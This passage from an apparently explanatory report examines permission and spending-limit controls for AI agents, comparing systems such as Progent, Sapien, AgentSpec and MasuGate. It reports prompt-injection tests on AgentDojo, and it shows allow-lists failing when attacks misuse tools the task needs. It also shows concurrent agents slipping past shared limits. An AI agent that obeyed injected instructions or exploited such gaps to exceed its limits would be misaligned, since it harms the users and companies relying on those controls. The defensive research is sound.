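Mandates can also state a purpose, which few financial instructions do. Mandato copies the declared purpose into every record of the agent's actions, so an auditor can later compare the actions with the purpose. *Bounded Agents* (2026) goes further and blocks permitted actions that don't fit the declared task. It relies on a list of the resources and types of action that belong to the task, which someone has to write beforehand. An agent assigned to answer customers' emails could still send a wrong answer.

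### What the tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested whether Progent could protect agents that read hostile instructions, for example in an email. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on a set of everyday tasks called AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second set. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The test assumed a careless user who approved every request to widen the rules, so a more careful user might get better results.

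Progent's figures depend partly on how often the AI model resisted the attack by itself. Tiffany and colleagues removed that factor by checking whether the rules allowed any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. Their 5–7% failure rate on AgentDojo is therefore not directly comparable with Progent's 1.0%.

Their results also show when a simple allow-list is enough.

| Attacks blocked | List of allowed tools | Sapien's rules |
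|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four AI models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Longer tasks, one AI model | 32% | 65% |

On AgentDojo, many attacks needed a tool unrelated to the user's task, so an allow-list could block them. In the longer tasks, the researchers chose attacks that misused tools the agent needed. An allow-list had to permit those tools, just as a card that allows purchases at a general store can be used to buy a television there.

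AgentSpec's rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, all the hazardous actions in a set of household robot tasks, and all the traffic violations in simulated driving scenarios. These results show that the software can enforce good rules, but someone has to write them. When OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote the rules, they caught 71% of the robot hazards and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Newer models may write better rules.

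None of these tests measured whether an agent used its discretion well. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't stop an attacker from persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product over others the user would also accept. Racioppi had not yet tested Mandato, and published only a design and a plan for measuring its speed and the completeness of its records.

### Limits that several agents share

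A running total can fail when several agents use it at once, as it can when two payments reach a card issuer together. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit from different accounts. The system checks each request against the total of 9 and approves both, so the team ends the day at 11.

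The agents use different accounts and share only the team's limit, so a lock on each account wouldn't help. Peng and Wu's prototype, MasuGate, identifies the totals each rule depends on and protects them until the action is complete. Agents that don't share a limit don't have to wait for each other.

A person's approval can also go out of date. Suppose a manager starts to review a 1-credit transfer when the team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and another agent spends the last credit before the manager answers. The approval would then be based on an old total. To keep the team within its limit, the system must either reserve the credit in advance or check the limit again before making the transfer.

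MasuGate works when one system controls both the limit and the action. Racioppi leaves open the harder case of an agent that works for several organizations, where quotas conflict or one organization's cancellation takes time to reach the others. Mandato's quotas also lack a settled rule for when one agent passes part of its authority to another. If an agent with a quota of 20 emails enlists two helpers, all three should presumably share the 20, but the system needs a common count to enforce this.

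### The case for and against reuse

The best argument for reusing these forms is that people otherwise often make vague requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "Handle my travel" doesn't specify a spending limit, acceptable airports, or whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. It recommends translating such requests into named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time. Each of these has a counterpart in a stock order or a card control.

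Managers already understand caps and expiry dates, so they can review an instruction without learning to program. The checks are also fast and predictable. Sapien's ordinary rules took less than a thousandth of a second per step, while its AI checks added between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds to a typical AgentDojo task. If a cap applies to something that limits the harm, such as server hours or the share of users who get an update, the company can estimate its worst loss before the agent starts. Other caps may still prevent a runaway agent from repeating a mistake thousands of times.

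The opposing argument is that familiar words can give false reassurance. A manager who sees "maximum 20" on a limit for emails may feel as safe as with a $20 card, though a single email could cost the company $90,000. Judged by the five conditions for a stable vocabulary, acts that are not purchases lack much of the support behind card controls.

| Condition | Cloud servers | Email | Live software | Personal data |
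|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable terms | Yes | Addresses and numbers, but not meaning | Test results and errors, but not every fault | Types of data, but not later use |
| Single enforcement point | The provider, for each project | The mail server, if the agent can't avoid it | The release system, if nobody can bypass it | Only for the first transfer |
| Shared meaning | Within one provider | For addresses, but not for types of message | Varies between companies | Varies between organizations |
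| Assigned losses | The customer usually pays the bill | Unclear for an agent's promises | Depends on contracts | Partly covered by privacy law |
| Affordable refusal | Not if it shuts down a vital service | Usually, since most messages can wait | Usually, except for urgent repairs | Usually, except in emergencies |

Purchases are all priced in money, so a company can add the price of a chair to the price of a train ticket. Sending an email and deleting a file have no such common unit. Acts like these also have no equivalent of merchant category codes. A company could label messages as "routine" or "contractual", but no outside body assigns those labels, and an agent that labels its own messages could get them wrong.

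Liability is just as uncertain. Racioppi modeled Mandato on the civil-law contract of mandate, under which one person acts for another, so that lawyers would recognize its terms. But according to the paper, courts have not settled whether signing a Mandato file is a legal act of delegation. If a company's agent sends the payroll file to a customer, the company has no way to reverse the transfer comparable to the rules for disputing a card charge.

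These objections apply mainly to copying the terms. An instruction of the form "at most N until time T, and otherwise refuse" works for any action a computer can count, but the company has to choose a unit whose worst case it can accept. For email, the unit might be a message from a fixed template. For personal data, it might be a record that a recipient can view but not download, with diagnoses left out.

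Some actions have no suitable unit. A limit of N messages, for example, doesn't help a mail server identify one that accepts a bad contract. The company could forbid the agent to discuss contracts, but to enforce that, the server would need to recognize such a discussion. It is safer to let the agent send template messages automatically and save everything else as a draft for a person to approve. If 15 of the day's 20 messages are template reminders, the person has to read only five.
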